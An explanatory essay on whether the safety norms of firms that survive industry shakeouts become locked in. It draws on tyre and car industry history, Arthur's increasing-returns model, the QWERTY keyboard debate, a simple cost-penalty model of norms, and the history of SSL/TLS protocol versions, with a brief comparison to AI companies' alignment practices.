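# Do the safety norms of surviving firms become locked in after industry shakeouts?

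## What shakeouts are and what lock-in means

An industry shakeout is a sharp fall in the number of firms after a period in which that number grew. American makers of cars, tyres and televisions all went through one in the twentieth century. The survivors are the firms still operating at scale afterwards. They keep their own ways of working, including safety norms, which are rules or routines that firms follow to prevent harm, whether or not any law requires it. A carmaker may crash-test every new model, and a software company may hold back each release until a second team has checked the code. Once only a few firms are left, their norms may become the norms of the whole industry and then be hard to change.

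The idea that survivors' safety norms become locked in combines four claims:

1. A shakeout leaves an industry with few firms.
2. The safety norms of those firms become the de facto standard, that is, a practice nearly everyone follows because it prevails, without formal adoption by a standards body or legislature.
3. The norms then persist, even when some firms would gain by dropping them or when better ones exist.
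4. Their persistence makes a difference to safety, for better or worse.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Some industries never thin out. Surviving firms can keep different safety rules for decades. A norm that a whole industry shares can disappear within a year of becoming expensive. A norm can also last because it is cheap and has no effect, in which case its persistence makes nobody safer. The claim about the number of firms rests on data, because economists have counted firms entering and leaving dozens of industries. The other three claims have no comparable body of research, and what the shakeout research implies for safety norms is mostly inference.

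### The course of a shakeout

Much of what economists know about shakeouts comes from Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons. Their *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (1997) followed four American industries (cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin) from the first commercial production through their formative years. Simons explains on his Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute profile page, *Ken Simons*, that they deliberately chose industries with very large falls in the number of firms, where the causes might stand out. Falls of 30 to 80 per cent are common among product industries, and some industries have no fall at all. The four cases are therefore good evidence of how a severe shakeout works but weaker evidence of how often one happens.

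The number of American carmakers fell from a peak of 272 to a low of nine, according to Klepper's lecture slides, *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*. The number of television makers fell from 105 to 21.

Tyres show the sequence best. Goodrich made the first American pneumatic car tyre in 1896, and by 1905 about 10 firms were in the business. Klepper and Simons counted 274 firms at the peak in 1922. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, later revised the peak to 278 and counted 122 firms in 1929 and 49 in 1950. Tyre output grew strongly through 1929, so demand had not collapsed, and by 1931 the four largest makers held 79 per cent of the market. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, note that most industries go through a shakeout and that output generally keeps rising while it happens.

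In Simons's account of the four industries, the number of firms fell because new ones stopped entering, rather than because of a wave of bankruptcies. The percentage of firms leaving each year stayed roughly constant. Up to 1922, for example, an average of 7.6 per cent of tyre makers left each year, which at the industry's peak would be about 21 firms. An industry of that size would still grow with 42 entrants a year, the average for 1917 to 1922, but would lose about 19 firms a year with two entrants, the average for 1926 to 1950. Tyres don't fit this account perfectly, because the exit rate also rose, to an average of 19.7 per cent a year from 1922 to 1930 according to Buenstorf and Klepper. But the number of tyre makers kept falling for decades after the 1920s because so few new firms entered.

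The end of entry may affect safety norms more than the failures of existing firms do, because new firms can bring different practices. After 1926, hardly any firms entered the tyre industry.

### Who survives, and why

Economists have argued mainly over three explanations of shakeouts, and each implies a different sort of survivor.

In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald argue that shakeouts happen when a new technology raises the size at which a firm works best. Firms that master it expand, the product's price falls, and firms that fail to master it leave. For tyres, they identified this technology as the Banbury mixer, a machine patented in 1916 for blending rubber with chemicals. If mastery of the mixer had determined which firms survived, tyre makers should have been patenting improvements to it around the start of the shakeout. Buenstorf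 and Klepper searched a list of 12,610 American tyre patents and found 17 that referred to Banbury, 15 of them invented by Fernley Banbury himself. The mixer's manufacturer also sold it across the industry and helped buyers install it, so it was unlikely to give some firms much advantage over others.

James Utterback and Fernando Suárez (1993) instead attributed shakeouts to the emergence of a dominant design, the version of a product that becomes its de facto standard. Before there is one, firms hesitate to buy specialised machinery that the next design might make useless, and newcomers with new designs still have a chance. Afterwards firms compete on production costs, and the less efficient producers leave. In tyres the obvious candidate is the balloon tyre of 1923, a wide low-pressure tyre that soon took over the market. On this theory patenting should have shifted from products to production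 methods at about that time, but it shifted much earlier. Tyre makers' patents on processes and machinery climbed from 1910 and overtook their product patents by 1915, seven years before the number of firms peaked. Simons adds that it is easy to pick out, after the fact, some standard that happened to settle just as firm numbers began to fall, and that such standards did not necessarily last. This gives some reason to doubt that a practice will become permanent just because it has become dominant.

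Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson (2015), in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, agree that exits often rise long before a dominant design appears, but they trace the rise to a single product that sells unexpectedly well, which in the car industry was Ford's Model T. So particular events may matter more than Klepper and Simons allow, even if the dominant design matters less than Utterback and Suárez thought.

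Klepper's own explanation is that large firms can spread the cost of research over more units. Buenstorf and Klepper set out the model. In each period a firm's profit is

profit = [p − c + a·g(r)] × Q − r − m

where p is the price, c is a unit cost common to all firms, r is the firm's research spending, g(r) is the amount by which that research lowers its unit cost, a is the firm's skill at research, Q is its output, and m is the cost of expanding. The firm does best to raise r until the last dollar of research saves one dollar across the whole output, which is the condition a·g′(r)·Q = 1. Each further dollar of research achieves less than the one before, so a firm with a larger Q will push r further.

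Suppose a firm must spend $20,000 to find an improvement that takes 10 cents off the cost of a tyre. A firm making a million tyres a year gains $100,000 from it and a firm making 10,000 gains $1,000, so only the large firm looks for it. In Klepper's model, rivals copy every improvement for free one period later, but the large firm still pulls ahead because it earns more during that period. As the leaders expand, the price falls until even the most capable newcomer could not make a profit, and entry stops. The price keeps falling relative to costs, and the newest and smallest firms drop out. Klepper calls this advantage of size increasing returns to research. It differs from the increasing returns in W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, where each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next.

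The tyre data fit this account fairly well. Of the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911, 11 became industry leaders, compared with five of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. The five biggest makers received about 78 per cent of the patents that went to tyre firms from 1901 to 1930, and only 75 of 530 entrants ever received one. The most important new product of the period was the cord tyre, which replaced cross-woven fabric with strong parallel threads. Firms making cord tyres in 1920 had a 52 per cent lower yearly rate of exit afterwards than other firms. This counts against another theory, that shakeouts happen only because many firms enter and then discover which of them are incompetent. If that were true, a firm's technology should not have predicted its survival.

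In televisions, the early advantage came from experience in radio, before the industry existed. Makers with no radio background disappeared first, then small radio firms, and the big radio firms lasted longest. If routines carry over with know-how, some of the habits that survivors spread through an industry may predate it.

One reason for caution is that Klepper built the theory that performed best and co-wrote the studies that tested it. Buenstorf and Klepper also concede that cause is hard to separate from effect, since a large market share funds innovation and innovation increases market share. No theory fit all four industries. According to AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, a reader's summary of the 1997 study, product innovation began to decline at about the start of the shakeouts in cars and tyres but increased after the shakeouts began in televisions and penicillin.

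Government can also influence which firms survive. Jaworski and Smyth (2018), in *Shakeout in the Early Commercial Airframe Industry*, studied American makers of commercial aircraft from 1926 to 1965. Firms that had held bomber contracts in the Second World War were more likely to have a share of the civilian market afterwards, even allowing for the qualities of their planes and for other government contracts. Boeing averaged 4.3 per cent of the commercial market for 25 years before its 707 succeeded in 1959. A carmaker with that record would have failed. Jaworski and Smyth also count penicillin, one of Klepper and Simons's four cases, among the industries where government played a large part.

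None of these accounts gives safety a role of its own. The cord tyre comes closest. It ran cooler, so it was less likely to blow out, and the firms that made it lasted longer. But it also ran for many more miles, which would be enough to make buyers prefer it, and nobody has separated the two effects. A safer product also differs from a safety norm. Firms could sell the cord tyre, whereas a norm such as inspecting every tenth tyre is a cost that the buyer may never see. Good research and careful conduct may well go together in some firms, and an industry where accidents ruin reputations quickly might select for care, but the shakeout studies don't show either. On their evidence, survivors won on innovation or military orders, so their safety norms were largely untested and could be excellent or poor.

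Klepper worries about what happens to new ideas after a shakeout. His slides list the limited vision of incumbents, few gatekeepers and "no outlets for dissidents" among the dangers of a closed industry. The American car, tyre and television industries all declined after entry had ended. His remedy is the spin-off, a firm founded by employees whose employer will not take up their idea. He had products in mind, but an engineer with an unwelcome idea about safety would face the same obstacle.

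### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, some of them minor. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes path-dependent effects as ones that "could easily have not occurred, if history had gone a different way". The cord tyre is a plausible example. In 1917 it had 10 per cent of sales and an uncertain future. In 1920 Firestone found that dipping the cords in a rubber solution made rubber stick to them. Dipped cords made the balloon tyre possible. It lasted much longer than anyone had expected, and by 1925 nearly all new tyres were cord tyres. If Firestone's experiments had failed, fabric tyres might have stayed in use for years.

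Lock-in is harder to define. The word suggests a state with no way out, which misses a case the Forethought essay describes, where people in power could change an arrangement whenever they liked but never do. Surviving firms can likewise rewrite their safety rules at any time, so whether the rules are locked in depends on how likely the firms are to change them.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if an informed observer would have been notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and would be much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. The paper is about artificial general intelligence and institutions that might last for millions of years, but its definition also works for an industry, where the relevant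 span is a few decades. Lock-in is a matter of degree under this definition, since nothing fixes how large the drop in uncertainty must be, and for that reason MacAskill sees no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence. A locked-in feature can also keep changing within a narrow range. The LessWrong post *What is lock in* credits a simpler definition to Stafforini and Vandermerwe, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

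Neither definition covers why a practice lasts, which matters a lot for safety norms. Between 1917 and 1925, it became almost certain that cord tyres would replace fabric ones, but makers and drivers weren't locked in to the cord tyre. They kept it because it was better, and would have dropped it for something better still. A narrower definition suits industries. Lock-in is a state in which a practice is very likely to persist because each party would be worse off replacing it than keeping it. By this definition, a norm's long survival is poor evidence of lock-in by itself. Better evidence comes from cases where a firm has a strong reason to abandon a norm but keeps it because abandoning it would leave the firm worse off.

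### Compatibility standards and safety norms

The most familiar examples of lock-in are compatibility standards, such as the shape of an electrical plug or the format of a computer file. These standards need little policing, because a lamp maker that invents its own plug loses its customers at once when the lamp doesn't fit their sockets. Each firm that adopts the common plug also gives the others more reason to keep it.

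Now suppose the same firm stops testing its lamps for overheating. The lamps still fit the socket and cost less to make, and the buyer can't tell the difference. Any harm comes later and may fall on the neighbours. Following a safety norm like this costs money, so a firm may have a reason to break it when all its rivals obey. By not paying for tests, it can undercut them. Universal adoption is therefore much weaker evidence that a practice will last when the practice is a safety test than when it is a plug design. For a safety norm to lock in, something has to make departing from it expensive. For instance, a large customer might refuse untested lamps, or socket makers might build the test into the socket.

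The distinction also applies to artificial intelligence, whether or not that industry is heading for a shakeout. An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, and an AI company here means a firm that trains such models and offers them to others. Alignment practices are the methods and rules by which an AI company tries to make its models behave as intended. Some companies put part of these practices in writing. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards, and a model specification is a company's published description of how its AI models should behave (Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its own a constitution). Alignment practices seem to be more like lamp tests than plugs, because software that a business builds on a company's model will run whether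 or not the company checked the model for dangerous capabilities before release.

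## When a practice becomes hard to replace

The common plug lasts because each new adopter makes it more appealing, an effect known as increasing returns. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how such returns lead to lock-in. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't mind which side they use, but each side suits them better the more drivers are already on it. One side pulls ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and soon everyone drives on it.

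Keeping to one side of the road is a safety norm that needs little policing, because a driver who ignores it is among the first to get hurt. Most safety rules that firms follow aren't self-enforcing in this way. The island example is still a good starting point because its reasoning shows how strongly other people's choices must influence each person's own before a practice locks in.

### Adopters arriving in random order

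In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters come to the market one at a time, choose once, and keep what they chose. Half of them (the R-type) have a natural preference for A and half (the S-type) for B. Each technology also pays more the more people have already adopted it. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, gives an example with numbers, in which nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B:

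| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type adopter | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 8 + 0.1 × nB |
| S-type adopter | 8 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |

While the two technologies are roughly level, everyone follows their own preference. A's lead over B rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type arrives. The two types are equally common and arrive in random order, so the lead wanders like the running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin flips.

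An S-type will choose A over B once 8 + 0.1 × nA is greater than 10 + 0.1 × nB, which happens when A leads by more than 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 adopters. R-types choose A anyway, so beyond that point every newcomer chooses A, the lead can only grow, and the market has locked in. The market locks in to B in the same way if B gets more than 20 ahead. In general, the lead must exceed the strength of the natural preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the full derivation.

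Lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average, assuming that an adopter who faces a tie sticks to their own preference. If the lead is d, the next adopter makes it d + 1 or d − 1 with equal chance. The average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1, so each adoption adds one, on average, to the square of the lead. Lock-in happens when the lead reaches 21 in either direction, and 21² is 441.

With a gain of 0.01 per adopter instead of 0.1, the lead must exceed 200 and the average wait is 201², or about 40,000 adoptions. With no gain, S-types never switch, so there is no lock-in and the market drifts towards an even split. Any positive gain makes lock-in certain eventually, but a market may run out of adopters first. In a simulation in *Competing Technologies* (2010), halving the gain per adopter to 0.005 often left a population of 10,000 with no lock-in.

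Arthur concludes that an observer who knows everyone's preferences still can't predict the winner, because the order of arrival decides it. In the example, each technology starts with an even chance, and a lead of ten adopters raises A's chance to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent. He also concludes that the winner need not be the better technology, and that a small subsidy stops working soon after lock-in. When A leads by 25, an S-type gains only 0.5 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy of 1 would win S-types back to B. When A leads by 100, the gain is 8, and the same subsidy has no effect.

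These results depend on some strong assumptions. Arthur shows that both technologies can survive side by side if the gains from adoption level off, as they might when there is little left to learn about a technology. The model also assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology, and that nobody ever reconsiders their choice. It needs many adopters too. If an industry's three surviving firms were the only adopters, the last to choose would face a lead of at most two. That lead could overturn a natural preference worth 2 only if the gain per adopter were more than 1, ten times the figure in the example. Tiny gains per adopter can therefore lock in a safety rule that millions of websites or users must adopt, but a rule that only three firms follow needs large ones.

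### The case of the typewriter keyboard

Economists have debated increasing returns mostly through one example, the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) made it famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, which describes how Christopher Sholes designed a typewriter in the 1860s whose metal arms jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. It sold poorly, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs that couldn't jam were already appearing, some with a more sensible layout.

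By the mid-1890s the industry was nevertheless settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers taught from the beginning on Remington's layout. He names three features that then locked the layout in. First, typists and machines had to match, so offices bought the machines that typists knew. Second, each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn the layout, and each typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy the machine. Third, retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers could by then change a machine's keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

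The party that found change most expensive thus set the standard, even though it had the least say over how typewriters were built. That account alone might have caused little trouble, but David also wrote that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

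Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior (*The Fable of the Keys*, 1990). In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they describe how they failed to find the Navy study in the national libraries and got a copy from a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and after 83 hours their speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 per cent. A second group of 18, retrained on QWERTY, improved by 28 per cent. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which understates any improvement. Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and by one account ran the experiment.

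Later trials were much less favourable to Dvorak's layout. In the mid-1950s Earle Strong tested it for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 per cent faster after 104 hours on Dvorak, and typists at Oregon State University had reached 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither of these two trials had a group practising on QWERTY for comparison. On this evidence, an employer with trained typists was right not to switch.

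### Can owners and foresight undo a bad standard?

The dispute over the keyboard led Liebowitz and Margolis to a more general argument. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with the contest between two videotape formats, VHS and Beta:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. If VHS and Beta were equally good, chance may have picked VHS, but nobody lost by it.
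- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret that nobody could have avoided. Beta might have turned out better in ways that buyers could not have known when they chose.
- Third-degree path dependence leads to an avoidable error. Buyers might have known that Beta was better, and that changing to it was worth the cost, and still have stayed with VHS.

They accept that the first two are common but argue that only the third shows a market failure. They think avoidable errors should be rare because somebody can usually make money by correcting them. They also argue that VHS deserved to win because its larger cassette recorded for longer.

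Arthur's example of lock-in also shows how an owner can prevent it. Technology A gives each adopter a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter. Technology B gives only 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. Each newcomer chooses A, but 100 adopters would gain a total of 1,885 from B and only 1,495 from A. If a firm owned B, it could pay the first adopter 6 to choose it, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 adopters and total payments of about 63, B would be as attractive as A and would improve with each newcomer. The owner could then recover its money by charging later adopters. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-in*, describe firms competing in this way, using introductory offers and price wars to win customers who will later find it hard to leave.

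Most safety rules, however, have no owner. A firm that holds the patent on a better plug can pay others to adopt it and earn the money back, but nobody holds a patent on inspecting every tenth tyre. The best remedy Liebowitz and Margolis offer for a bad standard is therefore mostly unavailable for a bad safety norm. Good norms also usually lack an owner who would profit from paying hesitant firms to adopt them.

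### The replies

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, accuses the critics of circular reasoning. They infer that no large inefficiency exists because somebody would otherwise have profited from removing it, which assumes that markets correct their failures. He also asks why only those who doubt that an outcome is the best one should bear the burden of proof. He says that to show path dependence, a historian needs to establish that several stable outcomes were possible, and that whatever selected one of them gave no real weight to the consequences that matter now. He adds that the picture of an industry locked in for good after a single fork is idealised, because real systems suffer more disruption than that.

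Puffert points out that the critics attacked the claim that a single typing contest established QWERTY's reputation, but never addressed the mechanism David proposed, the teaching of touch typing. The critics suggested that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did. Puffert also reports an estimate by Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. That would be a real loss, but probably too small to justify retraining anyone.

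The origins of the keyboard are still in dispute. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped its development. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the QWERTY layout was no accident. Early typewriters had trouble when neighbouring metal arms rose one after the other. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, QWERTY puts neighbouring arms in succession only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times for Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was close to the best possible design for a machine that no one has made for about a century. This weakens the idea that QWERTY arose by chance, but the layout has still long outlived the problem it solved, as safety rules can.

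Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the general question either. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's subjects never got stuck on the worse of two platforms in sixty runs of an experimental market, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). A replication, *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), at first produced the same result, but it disappeared when the experimenters raised a few payoffs for combinations of choices that the market would not settle on. Whether people escape a bad standard seems to depend on details that would be easy to overlook in a real industry.

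The British coal wagon may be a better example of harmful lock-in than the keyboard. According to Puffert, British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although by one historian's estimate larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Another historian defends the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries. Collieries and other wagon owners had a legal right to have their wagons hauled at set rates or to receive compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared. The owners' legal rights had made sense in the nineteenth century, when they protected owners against opportunism by the railways, but they kept the small wagons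 in use long after that.

The critics seem to be right about the trials, and right that employers were sensible to keep QWERTY. But a sensible practice can still be hard to replace, and their argument doesn't refute that part of David's account. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) gives the reason in its simplest form: a firm that switches alone pays the cost of switching and also loses the advantages of the common system.

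### Keeping a rule that costs money

QWERTY and a common track width benefit those who adopt them, by helping typists get jobs and bringing railways through traffic. A safety rule usually has a yearly cost. Typists need some keyboard layout, but a firm can drop a safety rule without replacing it, so switching costs give the rule little protection. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the codes and channels of information inside an organisation to long-lived machinery. That comparison suggests why a firm might keep its old inspection routine when somebody proposes a better one, since the staff, forms and training all fit the old one. It is a weaker reason for keeping any inspections at all, because abolishing them requires no new training.

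So what might make a firm keep a rule that costs it money? A simple condition helps. It is an illustration and not a result from the literature. A firm keeps the rule as long as

c < g × m + p

where c is the yearly cost of following the rule, m is the share of its rivals that follow it, g is what the firm gains by matching them when all of them follow it, and p is the expected penalty for dropping it. A one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine, for example, makes p equal to $1 million. The term g × m brings in increasing returns, and p covers any punishment that doesn't depend on what rivals do.

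Suppose a shakeout has left three firms, so each has two rivals, and g is $4 million a year.

| c | p | g × m + p when both rivals follow | when one follows | when neither follows | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | One defection ends the rule |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | The rule lapses even if all follow it |
| 3.5 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | The rule holds whatever rivals do |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | The rule survives one defection but not two |

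In the top row the rule looks secure, since it costs each firm 3.5 and is worth 5. But if one firm drops it, perhaps because a new owner wants to cut costs or because the firm misjudges the penalty, the rule is worth only 3 to the other two, so they drop it as well. No firm will restart it alone, because it would then be worth only 1. Two firms restarting it together would each get 3, which is still less than the cost. The rule would return only if all three firms restarted it at once, so its absence is now as firmly locked in as the rule was before.

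The condition also implies that a shakeout can make a rule easier to dislodge. With c at 3.5 and p at 1, a firm keeps the rule only while more than 62.5 per cent of its rivals do. In an industry of ten firms, three can defect and the other seven will keep the rule, because each still sees six of its nine rivals following it. In an industry of three, a single defection is enough to make the other two abandon the rule, because each then sees only one of its two rivals following it. Each survivor of a shakeout makes up a larger share of its rivals' competition, so its defection has more effect. But three firms can watch each other more easily than ten can, and if that makes defection more costly, p rises. Evidence from real cases would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

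The value of g is the hardest part to justify. For the overheating test on lamps it may be zero, because customers can't tell which makers test, and then the rule lasts only while the penalty exceeds the cost. It may even be negative, because a firm that skips the test can undercut its rivals most profitably when all of them are paying for it. If g is −2, c is 3.5 and p is 5, following the rule is worth 3 to a firm whose two rivals both follow it, which is less than the cost, and 4 to a firm with only one rival that does, which is more. The industry then settles with two firms testing and the third skipping the test.

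But g can be positive for some safety practices, and Puffert describes one in farming. Integrated pest management relies partly on predatory insects, rather than heavy spraying, to control pests. Pesticide drifting from a neighbour's farm kills these predators, so the method may be impractical for one farmer alone but work well when everyone in the valley uses it. Persuading a whole valley to change is hard, so farmers can stay locked into chemicals. Invasions of new pests and the spread of pesticide resistance have sometimes ended this lock-in.

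### What can keep a norm in place

Four things could raise g or p enough for a costly safety norm to last: compatibility, gatekeepers, imitation and law.

Compatibility keeps a rule in place when products must follow it to work together. If sockets accepted only lamps with a built-in thermal cut-out, a maker that left it out could not sell its lamps. This makes g large without inspection or punishment, and it comes closest to the conditions in Arthur's model when there are millions of adopters. Evidence of this effect would be a security rule that persists after it has become inconvenient, with no authority enforcing it. Compatibility should also make the rule hard to improve, because a better version would be incompatible with the old one.

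A gatekeeper is a firm that controls access to users and can refuse access to anyone who doesn't follow its rules. It can raise p immediately for everyone who depends on it, without waiting for a majority to agree. If users can switch to the gatekeeper with the laxest rules, however, several gatekeepers may have to act together. The condition also doesn't ensure that a gatekeeper will keep its own rule, and if it loses interest in enforcing it, p falls to zero for everyone at once.

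Firms also copy one another. Staff take their routines with them when they change jobs, buyers come to expect what most sellers do, and a manager can defend a decision by saying that everyone else made the same one. These expectations give g some value, but they depend entirely on m. Imitation is therefore the most likely of the four to produce the top row of the table, a norm that looks universal and permanent until one large firm abandons it. If imitation alone keeps an industry's norms in place, there should be sudden reversals, with several firms dropping the same rule within months of each other.

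Law raises p regardless of what rivals do. If it raises p above c, a firm keeps the rule even if it is the last to do so. How far law raises p depends on enforcement, since a fine nobody expects to pay adds nothing. Legislatures and regulators often codify what the leading firms already do. The coal wagons show that codification can preserve a practice after the reason for it has gone, and it may then take another act of government to remove it.

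## Web protocols: security rules kept by compatibility

Of the four things that could keep a costly safety norm in place, compatibility needs the least policing. Two old web protocols, which are sets of rules for how computers exchange messages, show the limits of compatibility. SSL, which the software company Netscape built for its browser in the mid-1990s, encrypts what passes between a browser and a website, so that anyone who intercepts it sees only scrambled data. Robots.txt, which dates from 1994, is a file in which a site's owner asks automated programs to stay away from some or all pages. A browser and a website can't exchange encrypted data unless both follow the same rules, but a program that ignores robots.txt can still read the site.

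### Netscape's protocol outlived Netscape

Netscape kept SSL 1.0 in-house and shipped SSL 2.0 with the first two versions of its Navigator browser, according to *The SSL 3.0 Protocol*, a late-1990s O'Reilly book appendix. Microsoft then wrote a rival protocol, PCT, that fixed some of SSL 2.0's shortcomings. Netscape included PCT's improvements in SSL 3.0, which became the de facto standard.

The two companies later agreed to hand the protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The engineers made some changes to SSL 3.0 and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) so that the IETF wouldn't appear to be rubber-stamping a Netscape product. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999. It was effectively SSL 3.1, and software still identifies it by that number.

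By then Netscape was losing the browser market to Microsoft, and the internet provider AOL bought it that same year. Yet Microsoft's protocol did not replace Netscape's SSL, so survivors' norms do not always prevail. SSL probably lasted because websites had installed it while Navigator was the leading browser, and any other browser needed it to open their secure pages. Microsoft could win Netscape's users without persuading any website to change its software. Makers of rival typewriters had similarly adopted Remington's QWERTY layout because other people already relied on it.

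Microsoft also had a reason to want the IETF in charge. *Internet TAO*, an economics paper that uses TLS as its case study, describes an implicit agreement among software makers to develop all future versions through the standards process. The agreement protects users from disruptive changes, but it "bars any individual innovation" and gives whoever owns the standard a competitive asset. Moving SSL to the IETF prevented any one company from owning that asset.

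Websites that used encryption had to use a kind that browsers supported. But browsers also opened unencrypted pages, so a site could skip encryption without losing visitors, and for years many did.

### Why old versions lingered

An encrypted connection starts with a short negotiation. In the versions up to TLS 1.2, it works like this:

1. The browser sends the number of the newest version it supports.
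2. The server, the computer that hosts the website, replies with the newest version it supports that is no newer than the browser's.
3. If the browser accepts that version, both sides use it for the rest of the connection.

A browser that supports everything up to TLS 1.2 uses TLS 1.0 with a server that supports nothing newer, and the user notices nothing. This lets the web upgrade piecemeal, but it makes removing a version hard for anyone acting alone. Suppose 3 per cent of sites support only an old version and one browser maker drops it. A user who regularly visits 50 sites, picked at random, has about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of them broken. Other browsers still open the site, so the user blames the browser that doesn't. The site's owner has little reason to upgrade, since nearly all visitors still get through. An online shop that drops the old version before its competitors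 also loses customers with old phones.

Each version stayed in use long after its replacement came out:

| Version | Published | Replacement published | IETF ruled it out | Years between replacement and ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 1996 | 2011 | 15 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 1999 | 2015 | 16 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 2006 | 2021 | 15 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 2008 | 2021 | 13 |

In 2016, five years after the IETF prohibited SSL 2.0, researchers found that about 17 per cent of servers offering encrypted web connections still accepted it.

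The time between the discovery of a weakness and the ban varied much more. Microsoft's PCT corrected some of SSL 2.0's flaws in the mid-1990s, about 15 years before the ban. Researchers demonstrated a practical attack on TLS 1.0 in 2011, but browser makers could mitigate it without dropping the version, which remained permitted for another ten years. When researchers published an attack on SSL 3.0 in October 2014, nobody had a workable fix. Eight months later, the IETF's *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) banned software from using it or falling back to it. A partial remedy may therefore have kept a weak version in use longer.

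The rule against falling back mattered because old protocol versions endangered even people with up-to-date software. Some servers failed to answer when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise, so browsers would try again with an older one. An attacker who controlled part of the network could make the first attempts fail, forcing an up-to-date browser and server to use an older version than they would otherwise have chosen.

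Browser makers ended support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by acting together. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop both versions in 2020. Users could no longer avoid the change by switching to another major browser, so the remaining sites had to upgrade. The IETF formally retired both versions in March 2021 with *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, after various governments and industries had already told their members to avoid them. Four browser makers can agree on a date much more easily than forty could, so in this case the small number of surviving firms made an outdated rule easier to remove.

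### Weak ciphers left over from export law

Some of SSL's weaknesses were deliberate. In the 1990s American law restricted the export of strong encryption, so software for foreign customers had to use short keys. These were typically 40 bits long for encrypting the data and 512 bits for the exchange that sets up the connection. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all even in the 1990s, whereas a 128-bit key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion. The 512-bit keys use different mathematics and would need to be much longer to be safe. Browser and server makers built these weak "export-grade" options into their products so that American and foreign software could still connect.

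The US government relaxed its rules on exporting encryption in 2000. In 2015, researchers found that 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were open to an attack that forced connections down to an export-grade key exchange. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 per cent used the same default 512-bit prime number. After a week of computation on one such prime, the researchers could break any connection that used it in about a minute. If every server had used its own prime, an attacker would have needed another week of computation for each one.

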